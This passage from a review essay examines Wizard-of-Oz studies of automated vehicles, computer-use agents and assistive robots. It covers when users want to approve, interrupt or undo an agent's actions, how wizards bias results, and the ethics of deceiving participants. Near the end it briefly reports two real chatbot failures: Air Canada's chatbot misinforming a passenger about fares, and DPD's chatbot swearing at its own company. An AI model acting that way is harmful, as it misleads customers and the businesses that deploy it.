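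When the 36 participants ranked the rides by comfort, 24 ranked the ride with only buttons above the ride with neither buttons nor explanations, but 12 ranked it below. Thirty-two found the ride with both the most comfortable, but it was also always the last, when they were most used to the simulator.

Industry guidance deals with a narrower kind of control, the passenger's ability to interrupt a trip in an emergency. In 2020 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE International, published a best practice on "passenger-initiated emergency trip interruption". The vehicle still has to drive until it stops, since the passenger may be unable to drive and may have no driving controls.

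Many of the wishes to intervene in these studies were about how the car drove rather than about emergencies. Passengers in Delft wanted gentler cornering, and some drivers in the Japanese simulator wanted the car to stop hesitating. An emergency stop would help neither group, and a passenger who only wants a calmer ride may not use it because it would end the trip. If a stop button is the only control, operators will learn little from counting presses about how often people wanted the car to drive differently.

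## What do people want from software agents and robots that act for them?

Someone who gives a task to a computer use agent has more freedom than a passenger in an automated vehicle, who has to ride along with whatever it does. They can watch the agent, stop it at almost any moment, or leave and come back when it has finished. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined how people want to use that freedom.

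The researchers began with the choices designers face. They reviewed nine agents announced in 2024 and 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Computer Use Tool and OpenAI's Operator, and discussed a draft list with eight specialists in design and AI. The resulting taxonomy has 21 considerations in four groups: how users give instructions, what the agent shows of its work, how users can control it, and what users believe it can do. The researchers do not rank the considerations or recommend particular designs.

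To see which of them mattered to users, the team ran an on-screen Wizard-of-Oz study with 20 people. Participants typed requests into a chat window and watched the agent's cursor move around a web page, while a researcher in another room worked the mouse and keyboard. Participants could press a button to interrupt the agent. The researcher encouraged them to think aloud, asked about their reactions and debriefed them at the end.

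Ten participants looked for a holiday home on Airbnb and ten shopped in Apple's online store. The paper describes six kinds of task but lists five for each group, because only the Airbnb group made a payment and only the Apple group contacted another person.

| What the researchers staged | Holiday rental | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A trip to Springfield, the name of several towns | Information on Apple TV, the name of several products |
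| Success | A home in San Diego for two adults and a dog | A yellow iPad with the smallest storage |
| Getting stuck | Waterfront homes under $500 a night: the agent cannot find the waterfront option and goes round in a loop | An iPad mini in the same yellow: the agent cannot find the colour and goes round in a loop |
| Finishing with a mistake | A home for 1 to 5 September: the agent selects the wrong dates | An iPad mini with a warranty: the agent selects the wrong warranty option |
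| High risk | Paying for the reservation | Asking for advice on the warranty: the agent opens a customer-service chat |

The two kinds of error differ in how easy they are to notice. Anyone watching can see that an agent is stuck in a loop, but a booking with the wrong dates looks like a success until someone checks the dates.

The participants all worked at the researchers' own company, 14 of them as engineers, and all had at least read about such agents or watched a demonstration. They were also carrying out assigned tasks, so they would not have to live with a mistake such as a holiday booked in the wrong Springfield. Dahlbäck and his co-authors' doubt about pretend buyers applies here too.

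### Visible, but not watched

Participants wanted to see the agent's actions on the screen at all times. The moving cursor helped them follow what it was doing, and some wanted it to be a different colour from their own cursor. Watching could also show them how thorough the agent had been. One participant said that if she saw it scroll past only six rentals, she would know it had considered only those six.

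Yet they generally did not expect to watch an agent closely in real life, because doing so would save them little time. They wanted to be able to look when they chose, and otherwise to see the agent's progress and whether each step had worked. One participant preferred no reports until the task was finished. Another suggested that the agent show only the main steps unless the user asked for more, like the "further information" button that a passenger in the Passat proposed.

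Participants had little interest in hearing about routine steps. One saw no point in being told that the agent was clicking the only button on the page, but wanted to know its reasoning whenever it had to make a decision.

Participants disagreed about whether the agent should present a plan before starting. Some always wanted one, to check that the agent had understood them. Others wanted one only for tasks that were long, risky or new to the agent. Participants also wanted to know when the agent departed from its plan. Someone who had approved a plan and walked away would otherwise assume the agent was still following it.

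### When should the agent ask first?

Participants disagreed most about how the agent should handle ambiguous requests. One compared the agent to a personal assistant, who would know which city he was in and choose accordingly. Another feared that the agent would take him to one product and he would never learn that another had the same name. Whether people wanted the agent to choose for them depended partly on how much a wrong guess would matter and partly on whether they already knew what they wanted. Those still exploring were more likely to want the agent to show them the options.

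Participants agreed much more about actions they could not reverse. They consistently wanted the agent to ask before it contacted someone or made a purchase they could not undo, but they did not necessarily want to approve every earlier step. One participant wanted the agent to log in, enter the payment details and stop just before the final click. Another thought people would let an agent pay for a pizza once it had worked a few times, but would hesitate over larger sums.

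Familiarity with a website mattered separately from the stakes. One participant imagined registering a bus card for the first time. He would want the agent to proceed step by step because he did not know the website, even though little could go wrong. Participants were more willing to hand over the whole task on a familiar site. These remarks only suggest that familiarity matters, because the researchers did not have the same people use both familiar and unfamiliar sites. Each participant also faced only one kind of risk, so the results can't be used to compare how the same person feels about an agent that pays and one that sends messages.

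### Stopping, correcting and going back

Many participants pressed the interrupt button, especially when the agent made a mistake or got stuck. Most then wanted to give it a new instruction. For example, when the agent could not find the right yellow, one participant wanted to tell it to forget the colour and carry on. Others imagined taking over for a single step and then handing control back, with a clear change on the screen, such as dimming, to show who was in charge.

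One participant pointed out that an interrupt button does little for someone who is not watching. Participants therefore wanted the agent to notify them of problems. It could do this when stuck in a loop if it can detect that it is making no progress, but it would not report wrong dates if it treats them as correct.

Participants also wanted to undo part of a task without starting again. One wanted to see the alternatives the agent had rejected, so he would know how far back to go. Another suggested displaying the agent's decisions as a tree so the user could pick an earlier branch.

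### What the study can support

Cheng and colleagues seldom report how many people held a view, so their findings show a range of wishes but not how common each is. They sorted 612 remarks into the taxonomy's 21 considerations and found no need to add another. This supports the taxonomy only modestly, because the coding started from its categories and the participants came from the same company as the specialists who had helped refine it.

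A second paper, *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026), does not add independent support. It reports a longer project on tools for designers, and the first part of that project is the same study, with the same 20 sessions and 612 coded remarks, which the team presents as its earlier work.

Press coverage has also overstated the results. According to *Apple Study*, an article on the German technology news site heise, people prefer less powerful but transparent agents to powerful but opaque ones. Participants did want transparency, but the researchers did not test whether they would give up capability for it. Every participant used the same kind of simulated agent, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on the interaction rather than the agent's performance.

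heise also reports that users want an agent to ask when a choice is ambiguous, whereas participants were divided. A further claim, that the nine commercial systems only partly meet users' expectations, has no basis in the study either, since the researchers used those systems to build the taxonomy and did not rate them. The article is right that participants wanted more control over actions with real consequences and more explanation on unfamiliar websites.

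### What does checking cost?

Participants in the Wizard-of-Oz study asked for confirmations mostly in the abstract, without having to put up with an agent that kept interrupting them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how often an agent should stop for the user to check its work. Software simulated the agent in their main experiment, so theirs is not a Wizard-of-Oz study.

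In a first study, eight people used three real agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and converting invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking the agent's work only at the end. One also said that if he had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's description of an action and the action itself, which a user who reads only the description will miss. In one case, the activity list showed a click on 4 July, while the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

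When a result was wrong, people usually checked it, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and then waited while it redid everything from there. They checked the result in all 40 runs, searched for an error in 35, and corrected one in 33.

Zhou and colleagues built a model of this sequence to find the checks that minimise the expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to a correct result is:

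*T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [S + F + R + V(m − 1)]*

*C* is the time to check the result, *S* the time to search for the error, *F* the time to explain the correction, and *R* the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*. *V* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end if later checks are in the best places. The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* at which the first error could occur. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no error is *p* to the power *j* − *i*. The program starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each step.

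A ten-step task with 20 seconds per step shows the trade-off. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent has to redo only four, which takes 80 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 9, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the earlier check saves only some of the search for the mistake. At 90% accuracy per step, the agent would get the whole task right about 35% of the time, and in those cases the earlier check would be unnecessary.

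In the experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The error occurred at the same point both times.

| | Change in time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| All errors | 13.5% less (229 seconds instead of 265) |
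| Early errors | About 29% less |
| Errors in the middle | About 2% less |
| Late errors | 4.5% more |

Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most did not find the extra checks disruptive.

The experiment does not show how many checks are too many, because nobody had to confirm every step. The time saving also seems to apply only to runs that contained an error. Each participant did one error-free run, with only one of the two kinds of checking. At the model's accuracy rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, roughly a third of runs would be error-free. Extra checks would lengthen those runs, which would be more common with a more reliable agent.

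How often people wanted checks did not always match how often checks were needed. Many participants considered the shopping task trivial and expected few interruptions, although agents often failed at it. The model called for frequent checks on this task because it used the error rate rather than people's impression of the task.

The model also measures only time, so a wrong payment counts only as a delay. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include factors other than time and require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Checks that save time belong at different points from checks that prevent harm. When booking a holiday, the agent should ask "Which Springfield?" before it starts searching, but get approval for the payment just before the final click. The participant who wanted to hear nothing until the payment would be protected from paying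 for the wrong house, but the agent might have to repeat the whole search.

The model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong, so it does not suit every task. For example, when one of the real agents chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, people could not easily tell whether it had made a mistake.

### Help that arrives unasked

An assistant can also interrupt people who have not delegated anything to it. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) began with an on-screen Wizard-of-Oz study in which 14 people explored a public dashboard on fatal police use of force in the United States. Participants thought aloud and believed that an AI assistant was following along. A researcher was actually watching their shared screen, listening and sending them chat messages, some drafted with a language model's help.

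The wizard offered unrequested help 70 times, and participants accepted it 38 times. One participant read a figure of 35% as 70%, and the wizard corrected it. Another muttered "whatever that means" at an unfamiliar term, but declined when the wizard offered to explain it. The researchers found that when people ignored or rejected help, the wizard had often chosen a bad moment, or should have asked first or stayed silent.

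The figure of 38 out of 70 depends on when the wizard chose to step in, so it is not a general success rate for unrequested help. A more cautious wizard might have made fewer offers and had a larger share of them accepted. People may also have taken up suggestions that did not improve what they learned from the dashboard.

Participants wanted to know what had prompted the assistant to act. One wondered whether it had reacted to her voice, her cursor or both. Participants also wanted to limit what it could observe and to adjust its level of activity during a session, because a person might welcome help at one moment and not at another.

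Khan and colleagues then built a working prototype, so their later study, with 16 people, did not use the Wizard-of-Oz method. The prototype could stay silent, ask whether help was wanted, or help directly. After trying it, seven participants chose to let it help directly, four wanted it to ask first, and two wanted it to stay silent unless they requested help. The other three said it depended on the situation. One who chose direct help thought that answering a question each time would be tedious and that he could ignore help he did not need. Ignoring unwanted help works for advice, which has no effect until someone acts on it, but not for a purchase the agent has already made.

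Nine of the 16 participants let the prototype use their screen, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity, but four of those nine did not let it help without asking. Some participants mistook its silence for a delay until they saw a record of when it had decided not to step in.

### A robotic arm that follows the eyes

In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) studied a robotic arm they were designing for people with severe motor disabilities. The user would choose a task by looking at an object, such as a bottle to have a drink poured, and the robot would work out how to grasp and move things.

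Twenty-four people without motor impairments tried the arm in a laboratory Wizard-of-Oz study. An experimenter behind them watched their gaze on a monitor and started the matching pre-programmed movement. The researchers also showed a video of the system in an online survey and analysed 34 responses. Fourteen came from people with severe motor disabilities and the rest from relatives, friends and medical professionals.

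Neither study compared different degrees of automation, so neither shows how much of a task people want to hand over. The survey asked which tasks people wanted help with. Respondents with disabilities mentioned eating three times, and drinking and picking things up from the floor twice each. Tasks mentioned once included scratching and doing make-up or hair. Relatives and professionals named tasks that any assistance system might take over, including laundry, making the bed and paperwork. The answers are too few to rank the tasks, but the difference suggests that carers' wishes are a poor substitute for those of the people who would use the arm.

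Two of the people who tried the arm were unsure whether it would stop if they looked away while it was working, a question the survey respondents did not raise. Another feared starting the wrong action by looking at the wrong object. People use their eyes both to command this robot and to see what is going on. If looking away stops the arm, the user cannot glance at the door while it pours a drink. Otherwise, the user needs another way to stop it. Some participants with robot experience thought the emergency stop was too far from the user, but a closer button would not help someone who cannot move their arms.

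Fixed limits protect people even when they are not watching the system, and some participants found them reassuring. Two felt less apprehensive because they knew the robot arm would not reach beyond the edge of the table. Some users of the simulated computer agent wanted similar limits, such as a rule that it could never open their health app.

### Actions that can wait and actions that cannot

An agent can wait on a payment page until its user returns, but a car that meets an obstacle, as on the Virginia test track, has only seconds to respond. Asking for permission is therefore practical before a purchase but not before emergency braking. The agent can also show the user exactly what it is about to buy and, unlike a car that has swerved, can often go back to an earlier page if the choice is wrong.

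But the difference depends on how much time there is to decide and whether anyone can reverse the result, not simply on whether the action is digital or physical. Zhou and colleagues point out that a software agent can permanently delete a file or send an email to the wrong person. A car can propose a detour several minutes ahead, let the passenger refuse it, and return to the original route if she changes her mind.

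Several wishes appear in both settings, although people would act on them differently.

| Wish | With software agents | With automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| To know the reason for a choice | When the agent has to decide between options | When the car stops or slows for no visible reason |
| To be able to step in | To give a new instruction or take over a step | To stop, take over or change the driving style |
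| To approve an action first | Before payments and messages | Seldom mentioned for individual manoeuvres |
| To go back | To an earlier step, without losing the rest | Possible for a route, but not for a manoeuvre |
| To stop paying attention | To do other work and read a summary later | To read or rest, though some passengers keep watching |

It helped when people already knew the route in Delft or the website an agent was using. The comments in Delft were mostly about smooth braking and a generous distance from other traffic, which have no counterpart on a web page. Control over personal data came up much more often with software assistants, which may have access to a person's accounts and files.

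Passengers did not ask to approve a car's manoeuvres, but this is weaker evidence of what people want than the requests to approve payments. Researchers in the vehicle studies mostly asked about comfort, explanations and taking over, and a passenger who knows that a car must react at once may not think of asking for approval. Researchers could test this by letting passengers approve manoeuvres when there is time, for example before a detour or before overtaking a slow truck on an empty road.

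Inattention is a problem with both vehicles and software agents. Drivers who were looking away on the Virginia test track did not intervene, and users of a computer agent expected that they would miss errors while doing something else. A software designer can have the agent wait for the user's approval before any step that cannot be undone. A vehicle designer can do the same for a change of destination, but must make sure the car can brake and steer safely without approval.

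## How far can findings from a faked system be trusted?

A passenger who suspects that a person is driving may be reacting to that person and not to a machine. Researchers usually ask participants afterwards whether they believed the car was driving itself, and the answers vary widely. All 37 passengers in the German Aerospace Center's Passat said they had, but only eight of the 35 people in Stanford's partitioned car did. In a ride study described in Ergosign's *Prototyping for autonomous driving*, 73% of participants believed it. The design firm counts this as a success, but more than a quarter of the participants may have been reacting to a human driver.

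When researchers ask participants whether they believed the system was autonomous, the wording affects the answer. Someone who has just spent an hour with a friendly researcher may find it easier to say "yes, I believed it" than to admit to doubts. The question can also raise doubts that participants didn't have before. Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026), in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, asked people who had talked to three versions of a robot whether any version could be controlled by a human, and 42% named one. Some of them may not have considered this until they were asked.

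It is better to begin with an open question, such as what the participant thinks was driving, before asking directly. Researchers should also decide before the study how to treat doubters, and report the results with and without them. Some studies have no check. Britten and colleagues did not assess how their drivers perceived the car on the Virginia test track, and they acknowledge that the experimenters in the back seat may have affected the results.

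### Does it matter whether people know?

Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning Wizard of Oz*, tested what happens when a robot tells people at the start that a human is controlling it. In a laboratory, 29 adults in Lausanne played three rounds of Connect 4 against a computer, with a small humanoid robot as their partner. The robot suggested moves and chatted with them after the game. A wizard in a booth behind the participant's chair controlled it throughout. Before the game, the robot told 11 people that a human was controlling it and nine that it was fully autonomous. It said nothing about this to the other nine. At the end, the researchers asked everyone whether they thought the robot was autonomous or controlled by a human.

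| What the robot had told them | Thought it was autonomous | Thought a human controlled it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human controls it (11 people) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It is fully autonomous (9 people) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing (9 people) | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Only three of the 11 people who heard the truth believed it. Perhaps they would have believed a researcher more readily than a robot. Still, the table gives us a reason not to assume that participants believe the cover story or the disclosure just because they have heard it.

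The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they liked or trusted the robot or in how intelligent they found it. But when the robot asked people to prove that they were human, those who had heard that it was autonomous gave fuller answers than those who had heard about the wizard (p = 0.039). Nasir and colleagues also report two differences in how often people followed the robot's suggestions, both at p = 0.05, but the test statistics (3.76 and 3.69) fall just short of the 3.84 needed for significance.

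The researchers suggest that studies may not need to hide the wizard in some situations. Their data are consistent with this but do not establish it, because a study with groups of about ten people can reliably detect only very large differences, of more than one standard deviation.

Two other studies partly support the suggestion. In *Only Trust a Hidden Wizard* (2024), a laboratory study of how pedestrians react to automated vehicles, some participants focused on a simulated vehicle that seemed to drive itself, while others could see a wizard with a remote control and had to imagine that the vehicle was automated. Trust, acceptance and crossing behaviour were similar in both conditions. In *The wizard and I* (2022), children who knew that a person was operating a robot saw it as less autonomous and less humanlike, but knowing this had no clear effect on how close they felt to it or how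 much they trusted it.

*Only Trust a Hidden Wizard* advises caution when the wizard simulates errors, probably because participants who can see the operator may blame the operator for a mistake. A visible wizard may therefore be acceptable for comparing two displays, but not for testing whether people override a car that has made a mistake.

### A person who drives or answers unlike a machine

Even participants who fully believe in the automation are reacting to a human's driving or conversation. When Schlögl and colleagues asked 20 researchers and designers about their difficulties with the method, nine mentioned delays caused by the wizard, seven keeping the wizard hidden, and seven keeping the wizard's behaviour consistent.

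A human wizard may do some tasks worse than the system being imitated and others better. In *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (Eberhart, Bansal and McMillan, 2021), hidden experts played a virtual assistant for 30 professional programmers in sessions of about 90 minutes. The wizards could not search long technical documents as fast as software would, but they presumably understood vague questions better than an assistant of that time. Such studies may therefore overstate waiting times and understate misunderstandings.

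Driving has similar problems. In the Virginia study, the car's adaptive cruise control regulated speed for most of the drive while the wizard steered, which removed some human variation. But the braking before the cardboard box, planned at about 0.3 g, peaked at 0.44 g on average, while the sideways force in the steering manoeuvre peaked at 0.29 g, close to the plan. The study was meant to compare braking and steering at the same strength, but the braking group experienced a stronger manoeuvre.

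One remedy is to use real automation for whatever it can already do. One of Schlögl's interviewees suggested giving the wizard a single well-defined task and letting software add the errors and delays. Researchers can also train the wizard to imitate a machine. *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) did this with a hidden driver, whose car 67 pedestrians and cyclists encountered at a crosswalk and a traffic circle.

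Researchers can also restrict what the wizard perceives, but Miniota and colleagues' experiment shows that this can have drawbacks. At KTH in Stockholm, 25 people each had three five-minute conversations with a robotic head about ethical dilemmas, such as whether courts should use robot judges. Each of the five wizards used all three control interfaces with five people.

| | Transcript | Live sound | Virtual reality |
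|---|---|---|---|
| What the wizard perceived | Video and a computer transcript of the user's speech | Video and the user's voice | Three-dimensional video and the user's voice |
| What the robot expressed | Mostly prepared lines in a synthetic voice | The same | The wizard's own words, voice and facial expressions |
| Average pause before the robot answered | 6.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Chance that the robot interrupted the user at a change of speaker | About 18% | About 14% | About 6% |
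| Time the user spent talking | 93 s | 106 s | 123 s |
| Users' rating of the robot's intelligence | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The first two interfaces differed only in whether the wizard could hear the user. The robot had the same lines and gestures in both, yet users found it significantly more intelligent and likeable when the wizard could hear them. The wizard's equipment therefore affected how users rated the robot, so a difference in ratings between two Wizard-of-Oz studies could come from the wizards' interfaces rather than the robots.

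The wizards who had only a transcript had to wait for the text, which was sometimes wrong, and struggled to time their replies. Limiting the wizard to a transcript is meant to make the wizard more like a machine, but it can make the robot slower than the machine it stands for. Researchers who do this should measure the robot's pauses and compare them with those of existing systems.

Users preferred the virtual-reality version on nearly every measure, but it changed too many things at once to tell why. It was also the version that 42% suspected of being controlled by a human, and about half of those mentioned the voice. Users may have liked it because they were talking to a person. Miniota and colleagues recommend more studies with such interfaces, partly because future robots will converse more naturally. This is reasonable for collecting natural conversation to train robots, but less suitable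 for studying how people treat a machine, unless software disguises the wizard's voice.

### Wizards who vary, or who know too much

Different wizards follow different strategies, depending on their expertise and manner, and Eberhart and colleagues add that a single wizard may try several and keep the ones that work. If so, later participants meet a better system than earlier ones. The script can change too. Throughout the cleaning robot study, according to Horizon CDT, the team updated its outline of which requests the robot would accept. That is sensible when exploring a design, but researchers comparing two designs should fix the script first and test both designs in every week of the study.

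The Virginia team used one wizard for everyone, which keeps the rides alike but makes the result depend on one person's driving. The Stockholm team had each of its five wizards use every interface, and accounted for differences between wizards in its statistical analysis. This prevents a particularly charming wizard from giving one interface an advantage, but five wizards are too few to show how much wizards in general differ.

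Wizards who know what the researchers hope to find can also influence the result. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) shows how much influence a wizard can have. In the study, 179 people chatted with what seemed to be an automated customer service, for instance about a flight or an online order. The wizards had instructions to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending, and they succeeded most clearly with the negative ones. Participants showed more anger and disappointment when replies were uncooperative or ironic, or missed the point.

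Steering people was the purpose of that study, but a wizard who only hopes that one version will do better could steer them in the same way, more weakly and without noticing. The remedy is to keep the wizard from knowing which version is running, as in the protocol for the shuttle that stops. This is impossible when the versions differ in what the wizard has to do. One of the Stockholm wizards said of the virtual-reality version, "I really tried to perform", and another felt a "higher degree of responsibility", so the wizards may have tried harder with it. In such cases, researchers can have people who do not know the hypothesis rate recordings of the wizard for speed and warmth, then check whether the ratings differ between versions.

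### The safety driver, the researcher's wishes and the short ride

Many cover stories include a person who could step in, whose presence reassured passengers in Delft and perhaps the inattentive drivers in Gothenburg. This reassurance is hard to remove because somebody has to keep the car safe. Researchers can estimate its size by hiding the supervisor behind a wall for half of the passengers. If comfort falls when the supervisor is out of sight, it will probably fall further in a car with no supervisor. Without this comparison, the results apply only to vehicles with staff on board, such as the automated shuttles in many real trials, and not to driverless taxis.

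People may also do what they think the researcher wants. Some drivers in Virginia may have let the car carry on because they thought the manoeuvre was part of a demonstration. In the Japanese simulator, the repeated questions may have encouraged drivers to intervene. Participants in Stockholm were told before each conversation that a different system would power the robot, so they had a reason to look for differences.

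Researchers can reduce this pressure by giving each participant only one version, which hides the comparison, and by having someone other than the designer ask the questions. They can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. If those who guessed correctly behaved differently from the rest, the finding is suspect.

A single ride is also a poor guide to how people will behave after a month. Many passengers in Delft felt most uneasy at the start, so one short ride may make automated vehicles look less comfortable than they would be in regular use. A half-hour session may also make people look more attentive than they would be after dozens of uneventful trips. Repeated short sessions remedy this and let the wizard rest. In the robo-taxi study, ten people used the car for a week. Studies on a screen can repeat sessions more cheaply. Labat and colleagues collected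 2,148 conversations, an average of 12 per participant.

### What 18 drivers and 27 interviews can show

Suppose that 18 drivers experience a sudden manoeuvre and none of them intervenes. It is tempting to conclude that people leave such manoeuvres to the car. But if the true rate of intervention is *p*, the chance that all 18 do nothing is (1 − *p*)¹⁸. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

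*(1 − p)¹⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.15*

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 15%. In Virginia, one of the 18 drivers in the steering group intervened, so the limit is higher.

| Interventions observed | Highest plausible true rate (95% upper limit) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 18 | 15% |
| 1 of 18 | 24% |
| 2 of 34 (both Virginia groups) | 17% |
| 0 of 59 | 5% |
| 0 of 299 | 1% |

These limits are one-sided. The usual two-sided range, which also has a lower limit, reaches 20% for two interventions among 34 people. To rule out a rate above 5%, researchers would need 59 drivers without a single intervention, and to rule out a rate above 1% they would need 299 (last two rows). Few on-road Wizard-of-Oz studies have close to 59 drivers. A manufacturer cannot learn from a study of this size how often drivers will interrupt a correct emergency manoeuvre.

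The calculation also assumes that the drivers are a random sample of the people who will use the car. The Virginia team recruited partly from a database of people who had taken part in or asked about earlier studies, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

Interviews with 20 or 27 people can show which concerns exist. If one person in ten has a certain worry, the chance that at least one of 20 interviewees shares it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With 27 interviewees, it is 94%. For a worry that one person in 20 has, the chances are 64% and 75%. Interviewing this many people will therefore reveal most of the common concerns and miss some of the rare ones, as long as people mention what worries them.

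Findings from a faked system reveal little about how common a concern is. Five of the 27 passengers in Delft said an override button would have made them more comfortable. Even if the 27 had been a random sample of older passengers, the true share could lie between 6% and 38%. The figure also counts only those who brought the subject up in conversation, and others might have agreed if the interviewer had asked them. A designer can learn from the Delft study that some passengers want such a button and why, but would need a survey to learn how many.

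### Comparing Wizard-of-Oz rides with real ones

The most direct test of the method would be to give people the same ride in a Wizard-of-Oz car and in a real automated one. Such comparisons appear to be scarce, and the road studies in Delft, Eindhoven, Gwangju and Virginia did not include one. Britten and colleagues (2023) explained that researchers had no access to Level 3 cars. They cited an experiment by Eriksson and others (2017), in which drivers responded to take-over requests faster in real traffic than in a simulator. This is a reason to test on the road, but it does not show whether a wizard can stand in for real automation.

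Nasir and colleagues describe a study by Tozadore and others (2017) in which one group of children met a remotely controlled robot and another group met an autonomous one. When the first group learned about the wizard, they lowered their ratings of the robot's intelligence, so they had evidently credited the robot with the wizard's abilities.

A team with an automated shuttle on closed premises, like the one in Coburg, could make the missing comparison between real and faked automation. It could record how the shuttle accelerates and brakes along a fixed route, then train a wizard to reproduce this in the same vehicle. Passengers would not know which ride they were getting. The team would need about 70 people per group to show that average comfort ratings differ by less than half a standard deviation. A non-significant difference alone would not show that the rides are similarly comfortable,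 because small studies often miss real differences.

### Is the deception justified?

The main argument for deceiving participants is that people behave differently when they know a human is controlling the system. Eberhart and colleagues call the deception necessary because people communicate differently with machines, and an assistant that learns from conversations between humans would learn the wrong habits. People in Lausanne gave fuller answers to a supposedly autonomous robot, which is some evidence for this. Deception can also be safer, because a real car that brakes for no reason on a public road is more dangerous than a person imitating such a car. The harm from deception is usually small and brief, and researchers can correct the false belief within the hour.

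Participants can't properly consent to something they don't know about. They may tell a machine things they would not tell a stranger, and learn only afterwards that a person was listening. Some may feel foolish when they find out. Deception also harms later research, because people who have discovered a hidden driver in one study will look for one in the next. Labat and colleagues asked their participants how familiar they were with the method, which lets researchers check whether experienced participants respond differently.

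A consent form alone does not solve the problem. IEEE Spectrum reports that several of the Stanford passengers who believed the car was autonomous had not read the form that disclosed the driver. The researchers had also designed the ride to help people forget about the driver. A participant who misses one sentence on a form is hardly better informed than one who was deliberately misled. For disclosure to be effective, someone should say it aloud and ask the participant to repeat it.

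Staged danger needs a stronger justification than a staged display. In Virginia, an experimenter told the drivers as soon as the car stopped that the event was planned, but the paper does not mention telling them who had been driving. Passers-by are less protected than drivers, because researchers can't ask for their consent before a seemingly empty car approaches without spoiling the experiment. Pedestrians who are frightened when the car lurches forward, as it did in the Stanford fieldwork, may also walk on and never hear the explanation.

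Sometimes the whole purpose is to upset people, as it was in a third of Labat and colleagues' planned endings if they used the three kinds equally. The harm is mild when the irritating chat is about a parcel, but it would be worse if the same technique were used in a conversation about a medical diagnosis.

Debriefing should correct every false belief. In Stockholm, participants learned at the end that a human had controlled the robot, and they could meet the wizard. Participants should also be able to withdraw their recordings at the debriefing, because they didn't know what they were agreeing to until then.

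Researchers have options between full deception and full disclosure. They can tell everyone beforehand that a person may be simulating parts of the system, and explain afterwards which parts were simulated. Or they can disclose the human from the start but keep that person out of sight, as the Dortmund group does with the driver of PAULA. Weak evidence from Lausanne and from *Only Trust a Hidden Wizard* favours disclosure in studies of displays, comfort and general attitudes. Deception is easier to defend in studies of how people respond to a machine's mistakes, because those responses are the most likely to change if people know about the wizard.

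### When a language model plays the wizard

A language model can play the wizard in a conversation, which removes much of the labour. It doesn't tire, can talk to hundreds of people at once and replies faster than a person can type. In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-4 and proposed testing such a wizard in two stages before relying on it.

In the first stage, the model talks only to copies of itself that play participants, so nobody can be harmed. Fang and colleagues generated 131 conversations of 25 messages each, many of them attempts to persuade the other side to buy an electric car or give to charity. They varied the instructions, the simulated person's background and the model's randomness. Software then scored the messages for offensive language, mood, readability and repetition. After fixing the problems found this way, the researchers move to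 the second stage, a smaller study with human participants.

The wizard's messages contained almost no offensive language. The software gave them an average score of 0.02, where 0.5 or more counts as toxic. Their tone did not depend on the simulated person's background. However, the messages became more alike as a conversation went on, and some conversations that started well later went off track.

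The first stage cannot reveal everything, because simulated participants are more predictable than real ones. A copy of the model may politely go along with a confused conversation, while a person might mock it, fall silent or ask about something personal. The automatic scores also don't measure factual accuracy, so they can miss false claims in a polite, cheerful message.

Newer models than GPT-4 probably stay on topic better, but controlling them remains the main difficulty. Labat and colleagues recall that Air Canada lost a small-claims case after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and that the delivery company DPD's chatbot swore and wrote a haiku about how useless the company was. An experiment needs even more control than customer service does. If every participant must face the same wrong booking at the same step, the wizard has to make that mistake every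 time and make no others. A human with a script can do this, but a language model may correct the mistake, apologise for it or add another. Researchers who use a model should keep to one version throughout the study, because an update partway through would amount to changing the wizard, and they should save every reply.

The human wizard and a language model can also share the work. Miniota and colleagues had a language model draft the robot's lines before the study, revised them by hand and let the wizard choose among them. In the dashboard study, the wizard used a model's drafts for some of the messages during the session. Both arrangements keep a person in charge of what the participant reads, but give up some speed.

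When a language model plays the wizard, participants who think they are talking to a machine are right, so there is less to disclose. But the model is still a substitute for a different system. Fang and colleagues stress that their wizard is a means of learning how people would react to a future system, not that system itself. If people forgive the errors of a model playing a shopping agent because it apologises charmingly, they may not forgive a different agent in the same way. In car studies, a model can take over only the talking, such as answering a passenger who asks why the shuttle has stopped, while a person still has to operate the brakes.

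## Does the ability to override a machine amount to human oversight?

Most Wizard-of-Oz studies recruit people as passengers, drivers or customers. Laws on human oversight deal instead with a person whom an organisation has put in charge of a system, often for the sake of people who never see the system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what this person must be able to do if the Act classes the system as high-risk.

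### What Article 14 requires

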